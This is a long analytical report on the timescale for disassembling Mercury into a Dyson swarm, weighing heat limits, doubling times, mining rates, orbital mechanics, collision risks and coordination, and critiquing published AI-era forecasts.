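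Repair can make a system last much longer than its parts. A system that can rebuild its own parts fails permanently only if something essential breaks during a repair. In a table by the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, a system whose parts last a year on average survives for about 110 years if each repair takes 10 hours, but only about 11 years if each takes 100 hours. Keeping spare parts on Mercury could therefore make a system last much longer by shortening repairs, particularly when the parts must come from Earth.

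Wear becomes more serious once waste heat has stopped the launch rate from rising. The swarm then gains a fixed mass each year but loses a fixed share of what is already in orbit. If lifting the material would take t₀ years without losses, the swarm is complete after

t = −L × ln(1 − t₀/L)

The swarm can reach full size only if the average collector lifetime, L, is longer than t₀, the time the job would take if no collectors failed. Launching raw rock for an aluminium swarm with 90% efficient launchers takes 44 years at a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin if no collectors fail. If collectors last 50 years on average, the job takes 106 years. If they last 20, the swarm levels off at less than half its full size. Builders could avoid this limit by recycling dead collectors in orbit, since that material doesn't have to be launched from the planet again.

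### Faults that many machines share

All these formulas assume that machines fail independently, but machines built from the same design or with the same faulty tool can share a defect, called a common-cause fault. Error-correcting codes do not protect against a mistake in the master design, and they ensure that every copy contains it.

Rapid growth makes such faults harder to notice. Suppose the stock of machinery doubles every year, and a new bearing design looks perfect but cracks after five years. By the time the first bearings crack, the stock has doubled five times. Only one machine in 32 is older than the new design, and the other 97% contain it. How long the fault delays the disassembly depends on what the engineers can do about it.

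| What happens to the defective machines | Delay |
|---|---|
| Engineers fit a new part that costs 10% as much as the machine | 7 weeks |
| They run until the bearing cracks, and all new machines have a better one | 8 weeks |
| Factories replace every one, but the old machines work until then | 1 year |
| All of them have to stop at once, and nobody can repair them | 5 years |

In the worst case, growth restarts from the 3% of machines that predate the mistake, and returning to the previous number of machines takes five doublings. At any growth rate, if all the defective machines stop, the delay is as long as the faulty design has been in use, plus the time needed to find the cause. For machinery that doubles every 16 days, a defect that stays hidden for a year would affect all but one machine in seven million, but recovery would take a year.

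It would take 20 setbacks of five years each to add a century. A flaw in the original seed could cause a longer delay if some later condition exposed it. For instance, every machine might contain an alloy that fails only when waste heat raises the ground to 800 kelvin. No machine would predate the flaw, so the builders would have to start again with a new seed. If this happened in year 40 of a 47-year growth phase, the project would lose 40 years, and two such failures would push it past a century.

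Defects that take years to appear and shutdowns of whole fleets have both happened on a small scale. The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators with a propellant that breaks down after years of heat and humidity and can then burst its metal case. Recalls began in 2008 and eventually covered about 67 million airbags in the United States alone, and mechanics were still replacing them more than fifteen years later. An industry that doubled every year could have replaced them much faster, but most of its airbags would have been too new to show the problem. Even a fault that damages few machines can halt the rest while engineers look for the cause. In March 2019, after two crashes, aviation authorities grounded all of the nearly 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then in service because they shared the flight-control software involved in both accidents. The American authorities kept them on the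 ground for 20 months.

Engineers could limit the damage by running a few of the oldest machines much harder than the others, so that ageing faults show up early. They could also introduce each new design slowly, or use several unrelated designs side by side. With three designs in equal numbers and a stock that doubles every year, losing one design completely would set growth back about seven months. Each extra design needs its own parts list and production line, which a 100-tonne seed could hardly carry. Engineers could wait to add designs until the industry was larger, since a small early stock would be easy to replace, as long as the original design kept working until then.

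## Digging, traffic and coordination at planetary scale

Even if no machine ever failed, the published schedule would require very fast digging, because nearly all of Mercury leaves in the last four years. Spread evenly over that time, this is about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, or 35 kilograms a second from every square metre of the surface (this report's calculation, like all those below unless a source is named). At Mercury's average density, the ground would sink by about half a kilometre a day. The outer rock is much less dense, at about 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, so the ground would have to sink by about 1 kilometre a day at first.

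### How fast mines go down

Mines on Earth deepen by tens of metres a year. McCarthy (2011), in *Production rate optimisation*, puts the usual limit for underground mines at about 60 vertical metres a year, because mines that deepen faster can't sustain their tonnage or ore quality. The upper limit for both underground mines and open pits is close to 100 metres a year, or 27 centimetres a day. The table compares this upper rate with several jobs on Mercury, assuming machines dig everywhere on the planet at once.

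| Job | Depth of rock | Speed to finish in 4 years | Speed to finish in 100 years | Time at 100 metres a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole planet | 2,440 km | 1 km a day at first | 40 m a day at first | 24,000 years |
| Complete aluminium swarm, 10 g/m² | 27 km | 18 m a day | 74 cm a day | 270 years |
| Complete swarm, 10 g/m², all rock usable | 1.9 km | 1.3 m a day | 5 cm a day | 19 years |
| 1% aluminium swarm, 10 g/m² | 270 m | 18 cm a day | 7 mm a day | 3 years |

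The limit of 100 metres a year reflects mining practice, not physics. McCarthy attributes it to how quickly miners can open new faces, how much room they have to work on them, and how long it takes to tell ore from waste. Builders who wanted every kilogram of Mercury could skip the sorting. Building an aluminium swarm in a century would require digging at less than three times the speed of the fastest mines, which seems achievable with better machines. Disassembling the whole planet in four years would require digging about 3,700 times as fast as those mines.

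Faster digging also brings up more waste. At the Henty gold mine in Australia, McCarthy found that the gold content of the ore fell by about 0.9% for every 1% rise in production. At most of the other metal mines in the comparison, the metal content fell by between 0.2% and 0.5% for the same rise. Builders who tried to pick out aluminium-rich rock would probably face the same trade-off, and would have to melt or launch the extra waste.

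Digging a kilometre deeper each day would also leave too little room for the machines. The Bagger 288, a German coal excavator and one of the largest land vehicles ever built, moves about 240,000 cubic metres of soft ground a day. That is enough to keep up with only 240 square metres of Mercury's surface, but the machine itself occupies roughly 10,000. Mercury's diggers would have to move about forty times as much material for the space they take up, and most of it would be hard rock. If the job took a century, they would have to move less than twice as much as the Bagger for the same space.

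Launchers and diggers need the same ground. If each launcher were a 9-kilometre track firing a one-tonne block ten times a second, removing Mercury in four years would take 260 billion tracks. Spread over the whole planet, they would lie 3 centimetres apart. Blocks of 1,000 tonnes would widen the gaps to 32 metres, but the diggers would have to work in those gaps while the ground under the tracks dropped by a kilometre a day. If the builders launched only enough raw rock to make an aluminium swarm, and took a century to do it, the gaps would be about 45 metres even with one-tonne blocks.

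Digging in a few deep pits instead would free most of the surface for launchers, but the strength of the rock limits how high the pit walls can be. In Mercury's gravity, a vertical wall of strong, unbroken rock starts to crush under its own weight at a height of about 18 kilometres, and cracked rock fails at much lower heights.

### Reaching the core

Only a project to take apart the whole planet has to dig into the core, because even a swarm of iron collectors could get its metal from the outer 135 kilometres. The outer part of the core is liquid, according to *Mercury's Internal Structure* (2018), and *A Validated Low-to-Intermediate Mass Planetary Interior Structure Model and New Mass-Radius Relations* (2026) puts the radius of the solid centre at 0.4 to 0.7 times that of the whole core. If lifting grows exponentially, as in the rebuilt model, the machines reach the core, 420 kilometres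 down, about 15 months before they finish, with roughly 70% of Mercury's mass still to remove.

The diggers would run out of firm ground before they reached the core. Models in *Influence of an inner core on the long-period forced librations of Mercury* (2013) use a temperature of 1,850 or 2,000 kelvin where the rock meets the core. The rock there can stay solid because the layers above press on it with about 5 gigapascals, some 50,000 times the air pressure at sea level on Earth. Without that pressure, rock like that of Earth's mantle begins to melt at around 1,400 kelvin. Rock hotter than this would therefore start to melt in place as the diggers removed the layers above it. The same process forms volcanoes along Earth's mid-ocean ridges. If the temperature rises evenly with depth, melting would begin about 280 kilometres down, when less than a fifth of Mercury's mass had been removed.

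In a fast project, the machines couldn't rely on a cool crust to stand on. Heat moves through rock so slowly that if digging lowers the surface by 40 metres a day, only the top 4 millimetres have time to cool. At 100 metres a year, the cooled layer is about 60 centimetres thick.

Pumps can move liquid iron, so it needs no crushing. But at 1,850 kelvin it radiates about 660 kilowatts per square metre, more than 70 times the intensity of sunlight at Mercury, at any machine floating on it or hanging above it. Cooling the core to 1,000 kelvin first would release roughly a megajoule per kilogram. Even if this heat reached the core's surface freely, a surface at 1,000 kelvin would take some 2,700 years to radiate it away.

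Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the project might run partly on the core's heat. At a megajoule per kilogram, that heat adds up to about 13% of the planet's binding energy. An engine working between 1,900 and 1,000 kelvin can turn at most 47% of its heat into work, so the core could supply no more than about 6% of the energy needed to disassemble the planet. Radiators would still have to shed the rest of the heat.

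The solid inner core may not provide a floor either. Iron's melting point drops as the pressure falls, but the iron also cools slightly as it expands, so it is hard to predict whether the inner core would melt. Even if it stayed solid, it would be close to melting and very weak. The easiest solution is to stop at the core, since the rock above it weighs more than 200 times as much as a complete 10-gram swarm.

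### Getting collectors into their orbits

Each kilogram of material uses its share of energy before it leaves Mercury and returns none until it is part of a working collector. Launching more cargo doesn't shorten the trip, so the full travel time adds to the processing lag.

Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for processing and placement together. Spreading collectors along Mercury's own orbit would take only part of that time. A collector still moving at 1 kilometre a second relative to Mercury after escaping its gravity, in the direction of the orbit, drifts to the far side of the Sun in just under two years. At 4 kilometres a second, the trip takes about six months, and the collector then needs another push to stop the drift.

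Launch windows on Mercury would add little delay. Mercury turns so slowly that a single fixed launch track points forwards along the planet's orbit only once every 176 days, but tracks all round the planet would nearly eliminate the wait. Parts from Earth could take years to arrive. The two planets return to the same alignment every 116 days, but the BepiColombo spacecraft, which saves fuel by swinging past planets, needs eight years for the journey.

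Getting material into tilted orbits is the hard part. Everything launched from Mercury starts out roughly in the plane of the planet's orbit, where it can catch only the sunlight emitted near that plane. A complete swarm also needs orbits that pass over the Sun's poles. Mercury moves at 48 kilometres a second, and turning that motion through a right angle in one push requires a velocity change of 68 kilometres a second. This takes about 250 times the energy needed to lift the same mass off the planet, and the paper's energy budget doesn't include it.

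Light collectors can make the turn with sunlight. A reflector that weighs 10 grams per square metre could tilt its orbit by about 13 degrees on each trip round the Sun and reach a polar orbit in 20 months. The time grows in proportion to the weight per square metre, so a collector of 100 grams per square metre would need 16 years, and one with the paper's 3.92 kilograms per square metre would need about 630 years. Heavy collectors would have to use engines. Ion engines running on the collector's own power at 50% efficiency could finish in about seven months, but they would use 1.5 kilograms of propellant for every kilogram of collector, even with an exhaust twice as fast as that of today's engines.

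These turns come late in the project. Orbits tilted by less than one degree can hold 1% of a complete swarm, and orbits tilted by up to six degrees can hold 10%, so collectors can begin work quickly during most of the growth phase, when a lag would slow the project most. The long turns delay the finished swarm, but by then the project no longer depends on further doublings.

Shading also becomes serious only near the end. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) notes that keeping collectors from ever shading one another would require more elaborate manoeuvres as their number grew. On random orbits, once the collectors' total area equals that of the sphere, another collector adds only 37% of what it would catch alone.

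### Aiming power at a small planet

The swarm has to send some of its power back to Mercury, which is 4,880 kilometres wide and up to 116 million kilometres away. Hitting Mercury is easy, because a transmitter about 600 metres across could keep a beam of microwaves with a one-centimetre wavelength within the planet's disc. Confining the beam to a receiving station 10 kilometres wide would take either a microwave transmitter nearly 300 kilometres across or a laser with a mirror of about 30 metres, held roughly as steady as the Hubble Space Telescope.

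At the longest distance, the beam takes more than six minutes to arrive. Mercury moves almost four times its own width in that time, but its path is predictable. Faults at the receiver are harder to handle. If a station breaks down, its warning takes six minutes to reach the transmitter, and power already on its way keeps arriving for six more. The station would need local equipment to absorb or deflect nearly 13 minutes of full power, or a second receiver to catch it.

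The beam's intensity is a separate difficulty. *The Undulator Radiation Collider* (2017), a design for a particle accelerator powered by a Dyson swarm, calculates that a tenth of the Sun's output would reach a receiver thousands of kilometres across at about 10¹² watts per square metre. The 10²⁴ watts that the rebuilt model sends to Mercury at the end would arrive at about 5 × 10¹⁰ watts per square metre, some 850 times what the Sun's surface emits. Waste heat would stop the project long before the beam reached that intensity.

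### What happens if nobody steers

The astronomer Brian Lacki asked how long a swarm would last after its builders had gone. In *Ground to Dust*, he first estimates how soon an average collector hits another. For a full swarm on random orbits, this comes to

collision time ≈ orbital period ÷ (2π × covered fraction)

in a shell about as thick as its distance from the Sun. Lacki then simulates what the wreckage does. The simulation treats the swarm as a well-mixed box of objects, follows fragments down to 10⁻²⁰ of a collector's mass, and assumes that collectors are slightly tougher than today's satellites.

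At Earth's distance, collision fragments would destroy a full swarm in little more than two days, although an average collector would go about two months before being hit if the others stayed intact. Debris from the first collisions is too fine to shatter a collector, but it blasts out craters, and some of the ejected pieces are large enough to shatter other collectors. By the same formulas, a full swarm at Mercury's distance would have a collision time of two weeks and last about six hours. Thin-film collectors might do better, because small fragments could punch through them without breaking them up.

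Lacki's table also gives a lifetime of 41,000 years for about 340 Earth-sized screens meant as a signal to other stars. But *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) repeats the conclusion that a full swarm of power collectors on random orbits would destroy itself at once if left alone.

Builders would coordinate the collectors' orbits rather than choose them at random. *Ground to Dust* recommends circular belts, each tilted slightly more than its neighbour so that nearby collectors move in nearly the same direction. Each belt has its own distance from the Sun, because two circular orbits of the same size always cross. If the shell is a tenth as thick as its distance from the Sun, the belts in a complete swarm of 1-kilometre-wide collectors could be at most 50 metres apart, compared with 5 kilometres in a 1% swarm.

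The planets' gravity would take hundreds of thousands of years to tangle widely spaced belts, but sunlight acts faster on lightweight collectors. By Lacki's formula for the push of sunlight, it would take at least about six months to change a 10-gram collector's orbit greatly, but far less time to make it drift 50 metres. Collectors therefore have to steer continuously. Lacki considers this possible because they can correct their orbits by reflecting sunlight or by catching one another with tethers as they pass.

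His result is mainly about upkeep, because the machines that build a swarm can also steer it. Most of the construction would be safe even without steering. In year 30 of the rebuilt model, the swarm covers about 0.003% of the sphere. On random orbits, its collision time would be over 1,000 years, and wreckage would take more than 20 years to destroy it. In the last few years of building, however, a guidance fault shared by every collector could turn the swarm to dust within a day. Restarting the computers wouldn't reverse the damage, so the builders would need several independent guidance systems before the swarm got that dense.

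Waste rock is a danger during construction too. Armstrong and Sandberg allow builders to discard the half of Mercury that they can't use. If launchers scattered it in one-tonne blocks on random orbits near the swarm, a block would hit each one-square-kilometre collector about every five minutes. The builders would have to collect the waste in a few large heaps or leave it on the planet.

### Whether coordination costs grow out of control

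Some critics of the 31-year estimate think coordination will be the real obstacle, because the work of coordinating machines grows much faster than their number, perhaps exponentially. If every machine had to deal with every other, the number of pairs would grow with the square of the number of machines. Suppose each pairing took up a billionth of each machine's capacity. A billion machines would then have no capacity left for work, and growth would end far short of the 42 quadrillion collectors in a complete swarm.

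Few jobs need every pair of machines to communicate. A digger has to coordinate with the diggers beside it and the launcher it supplies. If each machine deals with a fixed number of neighbours, the amount of communication per machine stays the same however many machines there are. Some decisions concern the whole project, such as how many launchers to build next year, but a chain of command can handle them. If each coordinator oversees 100 units, nine levels are enough for 42 quadrillion collectors, and together the coordinators add only about 1% to the number of machines.

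Signal delays are short compared with the weeks or months the machinery takes to double. A message crosses Mercury in a fraction of a second and the swarm in less than seven minutes. Collectors would still have to make urgent decisions by themselves.

Local control works better when collectors are in orderly orbits than in random ones. A 10-gram reflector needs about 15 minutes to move aside by its own width of 1 kilometre. In a full swarm on random orbits, some 60 million other collectors would be close enough to reach it in that time. In orderly belts, its neighbours barely move relative to it, so it can track only those.

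Satellites in Earth orbit provide some evidence for both sides. SpaceX told the American communications regulator that its Starlink satellites made about 25,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months to May 2023 and about 50,000 in the six months to May 2024. The fleet had grown by about half, so the number of manoeuvres rose roughly with the square of its size, although a stricter safety margin may explain part of the increase. The critics are right that close encounters increase faster than the number of satellites, but software handles nearly all of them, and the fleet has kept growing.

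Starlink's satellites, around 10,000 in all, together cover about a billionth of the sphere on which they fly, so they are evidence only that automatic steering works in sparse traffic. A 1% swarm on well-spaced belts might not be much harder to steer, but a complete swarm with belts 50 metres apart has no close precedent.

Very large projects on Earth usually run late. Bent Flyvbjerg found that fewer than one in ten of some 16,000 large projects finished on time and within budget. McCarthy cites a comparison of 60 mines in which 35% never reached their planned rate of production. But overruns vary with the kind of project. In Flyvbjerg's data, nuclear power stations cost more than twice their budgets on average, while solar farms exceeded theirs by about 1%. He credits the difference to standard modules, which workers get better at installing with repetition. Collectors resemble solar panels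 in this respect, but the first complete factory on Mercury is more like a nuclear power station.

Even if coordination required many extra machines and much more energy, it would delay a growing swarm only moderately. Using half of all capacity for coordination would be like halving the collectors' output, which adds about five years in the rebuilt model. Coordination would cause a longer delay if it kept collectors waiting. If every batch sat in orbit for an extra five years before someone assigned it a place, the project would take more than twenty years longer.

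### Ownership and permission

Disagreement over who may take Mercury apart could also delay the work. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of a planet as their territory, but it is unclear about whether a company may keep what it digs up there. The United States, Luxembourg and a few other countries have passed laws that allow this, but no treaty covers the removal of a whole planet.

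Like Mercury, the seabed beyond national waters belongs to no country. Governments began negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention in 1973, and it came into force in 1994. More than thirty years later, they still hadn't agreed on the rules for commercial mining there.

A dispute before the start would delay the finish by as long as it lasted, but a figure like 31 years wouldn't include that delay, because it is counted from the first square kilometre of panels. A halt during the growth phase would also delay the finish by about as long as it lasted, if the machines stayed in working order. Twenty years of negotiation would affect the finish date more than most of the engineering inputs in the paper.

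Owners who didn't trust one another might build separate swarms, and a fault in one could send debris through all of them. They would have to agree on orbital belts and traffic rules before space near Mercury's orbit became crowded. A complete swarm would also take most of Earth's sunlight, so anyone living there would have strong reason to object. A 1% swarm spread evenly around the Sun would dim sunlight on Earth by only about 1%. But if the collectors stayed in a narrow band near the plane of Mercury's orbit, they could hide most of the Sun for several days twice a year, when Earth crosses that plane. The builders could avoid this by turning each collector edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun.

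## Combining the limits: which one sets the date

Years of negotiation add directly to a completion date, but the physical limits interact. Doubling time controls how soon the machines reach the heat limit, and the heat limit then controls how fast the remaining material can leave. One formula can cover both phases (own arithmetic, as is every figure below without a named source):

completion time = T × n + E ÷ P

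T is the doubling time, and n is the number of doublings needed to grow from the seed's power to the most power that machines on Mercury can use without overheating the planet. E is the energy needed to lift whatever is still on the ground when power reaches that limit, and P is the part of that power used for lifting.

Take a surface at 1,000 kelvin, which radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If half the power turns into heat on the ground, the machines can use twice that, or 8.5 × 10¹⁸ watts. Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of collector delivers 3 × 10⁹ watts, so

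n = log₂(8.5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 31.4 doublings

At eight months each, these take 21 years. The launchers then lift 470 million tonnes a second. At that rate, they would need 28 years to launch a complete swarm of 10 grams per square metre, but they have already launched about one year's worth during the growth phase. That leaves about 27 years, for a total of 48.

When launches grow steadily, the total amount launched equals what would be launched in 1.44 doubling times at the final rate. If the whole job is smaller than the total reached by the time heat becomes a problem, it ends before then, and the planet's temperature doesn't affect how long it takes.

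The power in this formula is only what machines on Mercury can use. A swarm of thin collectors could supply far more than that. Within about a minute, a collector weighing 10 grams per square metre gathers as much energy as its launch used. With collectors that light, the doubling time depends mainly on how quickly builders can add launchers, receivers and factories.

### Completion times for three jobs

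The next table applies the formula to three amounts of material. The word in brackets is the phase that takes longer.

| Doubling time | Surface | Whole planet | Complete swarm, 10 g/m² | Complete swarm, 1 g/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 K | 22,000 years (heat) | 31 years (heat) | 5.3 years (about equal) |
| 1 month | 2,000 K | 1,400 years (heat) | 4.6 years (growth) | 3.0 years (growth) |
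| 8 months | 1,000 K | 22,000 years (heat) | 48 years (heat) | 23 years (growth) |
| 8 months | 2,000 K | 1,400 years (heat) | 24 years (growth) | 22 years (growth) |
| 3 years | 1,000 K | 22,000 years (heat) | 118 years (growth) | 92 years (growth) |
| 3 years | 2,000 K | 1,500 years (heat) | 102 years (growth) | 92 years (growth) |

These times run until the last launch, so with a five-year processing lag, the last collectors start work five years later. The swarm columns assume that everything launched ends up in a collector and that refining adds no heat on the planet. If builders refine aluminium on the ground, launching at 1,000 kelvin takes 190 years instead of 28.

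Doubling time hardly affects how long it takes to disassemble the whole planet. The growth phase would last as long as the heat-limited phase only if each doubling took about 680 years at 1,000 kelvin, or 38 years at 2,000 kelvin. With a 1,000-kelvin surface, the two phases are equally long at a doubling time of ten months for the 10-gram swarm and one month for the 1-gram swarm.

To take apart the whole planet within a century, builders with an eight-month doubling time would have to get rid of heat about 300 times faster than a bare surface at 1,000 kelvin does. Orbital rings might come close to that.

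### Changing one input at a time

The middle row is the one to vary. It assumes a 10-gram swarm with an eight-month doubling time, a surface at 1,000 kelvin, and half the power becoming heat. The growth and heat columns give the years spent in each phase.

| Change | Growth | Heat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 27 | 48 |
| Seed 1,000 times as powerful | 14 | 27 | 42 |
| Seed 1,000 times weaker | 28 | 27 | 55 |
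| Doubling time of 4 months | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Doubling time of 16 months | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| Surface at 800 K | 20 | 68 | 88 |
| Surface at 1,200 K | 22 | 13 | 34 |
| Collectors of 5 g/m² | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| Collectors of 20 g/m² | 21 | 56 | 77 |
| 90% launch efficiency | 22 | 2 | 25 |
| 10% launch efficiency | 20 | 255 | 275 |

The seed's power has little influence because a tenfold change in it adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. But 3 gigawatts is a lot for a first shipment. The aluminium smelting cell in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* handles about 62 trillion joules of embodied energy a year, or roughly 10 watts per kilogram of its mass. At that rate, a 100-tonne seed like NASA's could use only about a megawatt. Reaching 3 gigawatts from there takes nearly 12 more doublings, which adds eight years if each doubling takes eight months, or 35 years if each takes three years.

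The length of the growth phase is proportional to the doubling time. If the doubling time changes along the way, the length is the sum of the individual doublings. If it started at a year and halved after every three doublings until it reached a week, the whole disassembly would take about 35 years. Machinery that improves this quickly soon reaches the heat limit.

Shortening the doubling time below a month would also save little. Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days for the energy supply of an industry based on advanced nanotechnology, if it could do all its work locally, without long-distance transport. He notes that some algae and bacteria double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or hold a large structure together. Even if growth were instant, a surface at 1,000 kelvin would still need 28 years to shed the heat from launching a 10-gram swarm.

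The heat limit rises with the fourth power of temperature, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 kelvin divides the length of the heat-limited phase by 16. But it also raises the power the machines can use, so they need four more doublings to reach the limit. If they double slowly, the disassembly finishes before there are enough machines to use the extra power, which is why the table shows 92 years for the 1-gram swarm at both temperatures.

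The collectors' areal density affects the schedule almost as much as launch efficiency does, and its value is uncertain. At 28 grams per square metre instead of 10, the baseline disassembly would take a century. At 100 grams, a plausible figure for collectors that carry engines and radiators, it would take about 300 years. Launchers with 90% efficiency would cut the time for the 100-gram swarm to 53 years, if receivers and refineries added no heat.

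A complete swarm could therefore take centuries for either of two ordinary reasons. The first is slow growth. With 10-gram collectors, the job takes a century if the doubling time averages 2.4 years, and three centuries if it averages nine years. The second is a heavy collector launched by inefficient machinery, which faster growth cannot compensate for.

### When growth stops early

The formula assumes that machinery keeps doubling until heat stops it. If the factories depend on imports, they may never reach that limit. With an import share of 1% and a million tonnes of imports a year, machinery that handles 10 watts per kilogram stops growing exponentially at about a trillion watts, roughly a nine-millionth of the heat limit. The factories would have to cut their import share to about one part in 900 million before they could reach the heat limit with an eight-month doubling time.

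Labour has the same effect if machines can't run the factories. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* describes a fully robotic, independent factory as beyond current technology and suggests that perhaps only a civilisation with a Dyson sphere would build one, in the very distant future. The Mercury plan reverses that order, with the factory built before the sphere. If the paper were right, human supervisors would limit the pace, and the doubling time of machinery would be irrelevant. But the paper's claim is about present technology, and the forecasts here start with AI systems that can already do the supervisors' work.

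Failures can also keep the machines from reaching the limit. When each machine builds two successors over eight months and then wears out, the growth phase lasts between a century and a millennium only if about 42% to 49% of the successors never work. A project in that range would have good reason to stop and fix its machines.

In the heat-limited phase, the collectors' lifetime matters more. If they last 20 years on average and nobody recycles them, a 10-gram swarm levels off at about 70% of full size, whatever the doubling time.

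### Forecasts of a few years

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, made a simple version of this estimate in an online discussion. He started with a colony of a million tonnes and took Mercury's mass as roughly 10²³ kilograms, so the colony had to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴, which takes about 46 doublings. Assuming one month per doubling, he concluded that disassembling Mercury could take about four years.

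His arithmetic is correct, and he said that it left out heat. With machinery that handles 10 watts per kilogram, his colony would reach the heat limit of a 1,000-kelvin surface after two and a half years, with some 22,000 years of lifting still to do. Finishing in about four years with launchers that waste half their energy would require Mercury's surface to be around 16,000 kelvin, nearly three times as hot as the Sun's.

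Kokotajlo suggested that builders might avoid the heat problem by taking apart many cold asteroids. That would work, but the asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so the job would become building a light swarm rather than removing a planet. His estimate of four years is close to the table's 5.3 years for a light swarm of 1 gram per square metre at 1,000 kelvin. The one-month doubling time is the weaker part of the estimate. It falls within Binder's range for a solar power supply, but nobody has shown that a complete industry could match it.

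Ajeya Cotra, who also studies the future of AI, expects advanced technology even sooner. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, she writes that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could. After a year or two, they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies" such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

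Cotra's forecast is about invention, and the Mercury estimate starts after invention has finished, so the two are compatible. A single fast spacecraft also doesn't need a swarm. One of the probes in Armstrong and Sandberg has a launch mass of 5 kilograms and travels at 99% of the speed of light. It needs about as much energy as humanity uses in three and a half days, including the losses of a launcher with 50% efficiency and the antimatter the probe carries to slow down. Someone could therefore accept Cotra's forecast of a year or two for the first such craft and still expect the swarm to take a century.

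In a longer forecast, given in an interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra sees a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers, with 10,000 years of progress in 25. Whether a swarm could be part of that depends mostly on doubling time. A 3-gigawatt seed that started work on Mercury in 2035 would have 15 years. A doubling time of six months would be just enough to launch a 1% swarm of 10-gram collectors by 2050. A complete swarm would require a doubling time below five months and a surface at 2,000 kelvin, or much more efficient launchers.

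Other published schedules are much slower. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm built from Mars to supply Earth. Its builders keep adding mass drivers and divert a chosen percentage of the swarm's power to further growth. In the simulations, the swarm matches Earth's 2019 power consumption if that percentage is at least 50. Each percentage point above 50 brings the date forward by only a few months and leaves Earth with less power in the meantime. The paper estimates that construction could begin in the late 2030s and that the swarm could meet Earth's needs by 2090.

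A swarm that grows from 3 gigawatts to Earth's power consumption in about 50 years doubles roughly every four years. At that pace, building a complete 10-gram swarm from Mercury would take about 150 years. But the paper stops the swarm's growth once Earth has enough power, and its schedule relied on a first large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which didn't happen. The paper is better evidence of what a cautious programme might look like than of how fast advanced machines could grow.

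### What a better forecast would specify

Epoch AI proposes three steps for improving such forecasts. A researcher first picks one technology and defines it concretely. The researcher then states assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can control. As one starting point, Epoch AI suggests assuming an AI system that can replace any remote worker while using the computing power of a single H100, a common AI chip. Finally, the researcher estimates how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

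Epoch AI prefers this to forecasting economic growth, because even a hundredfold rise in gross domestic product wouldn't show whether anyone had reached the stars. It is also wary of arguing from fruit flies, whose numbers double in days, because it's unclear whether the comparison applies to machines. Binder's work on energy is the only public work it knows of that follows the proposed method.

For Mercury, the first step is easy to get wrong because "a Dyson swarm" could mean any column of the table. At 1,000 kelvin with monthly doubling, the choice of column alone changes the answer from five years to 22,000. A forecast should state the share of sunlight collected, the areal density, and whether its end date is the last launch or the last working collector.

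The Mercury estimate leaves out the second step. Nobody has estimated how long a given number of AI workers would take to design a factory that can make all its own parts, test it and deliver it to Mercury. Some of that time would be spent waiting. For example, testing whether bearings last five years in Mercury's heat takes five years unless engineers find a reliable way to speed up the ageing.

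Epoch AI expects the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, so it asks what a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build. If they could do the job in a few years, smarter systems could too. Otherwise, the analysis would at least show which capabilities the disagreement depends on.

More capable AI could improve the inputs that depend on design by shortening doubling times, replacing imported parts, catching faults earlier and making collectors lighter. It could not make a black surface at 1,000 kelvin radiate more than 57 kilowatts per square metre. It might find a way around that limit, for instance by using asteroids or building rings, but a forecast that relies on this should specify the method so that others can check it.

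Binder's results need similar care. He discussed them with Moorhouse (2026) in the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?* Someone who reposted the interview objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about how likely one is. The same applies to every cell in the table above. Each gives the time for a project that somebody has decided to carry out and that continues without a long halt.

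### What a century of delay would cost

Arguments for hurrying often begin with the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates the relative loss at about one part in five billion per year.

A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A signal sent today could eventually reach places now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year that distance shrinks by about one light year, and because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by three parts in 16.5 billion. A delay of a century would shrink that volume by about one part in 50 million, and even 22,000 years would shrink it by only about four parts in a million.

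Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies. At Ord's rate of loss, waiting a century would put roughly 80 of them out of reach. Probes at 80% of the speed of light could reach only 760 million, a loss of more than three billion. Anyone who wants to reach as many galaxies as possible should therefore wait the century if it yields the faster probe.

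In absolute terms, the loss from delay can still look enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that every year of delay means a vast number of happy lives are never lived. He nevertheless concludes that even people who want to maximise total happiness should put safety before speed, because the probability that colonisation eventually happens matters most. On this reasoning and Ord's figure, a century of caution would be worth the wait if it lowered the risk of losing that future entirely by more than one in 50 million.

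A delay in finishing the swarm may not delay expansion. The probes need the output of a complete swarm for six hours, or of one a thousandth as large for about eight months. In the 48-year case, the builders have launched a thousandth of the swarm by about year 18 and 3.4% of it by the time heat stops the machinery from growing. Inefficient launchers that stretched the job from 48 years to 275 would delay the first thousandth by less than two years. Slow doubling, by contrast, delays the first collectors as well as the last.

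### When a few years could decide a contest

Competition between countries or companies makes short delays matter much more. If two rivals' industries grow exponentially at the same rate, a one-year head start makes the leader's industry 1.3 times as large as the other's when the doubling time is three years, 2.8 times as large when it is eight months, and about 4,000 times as large when it is one month.

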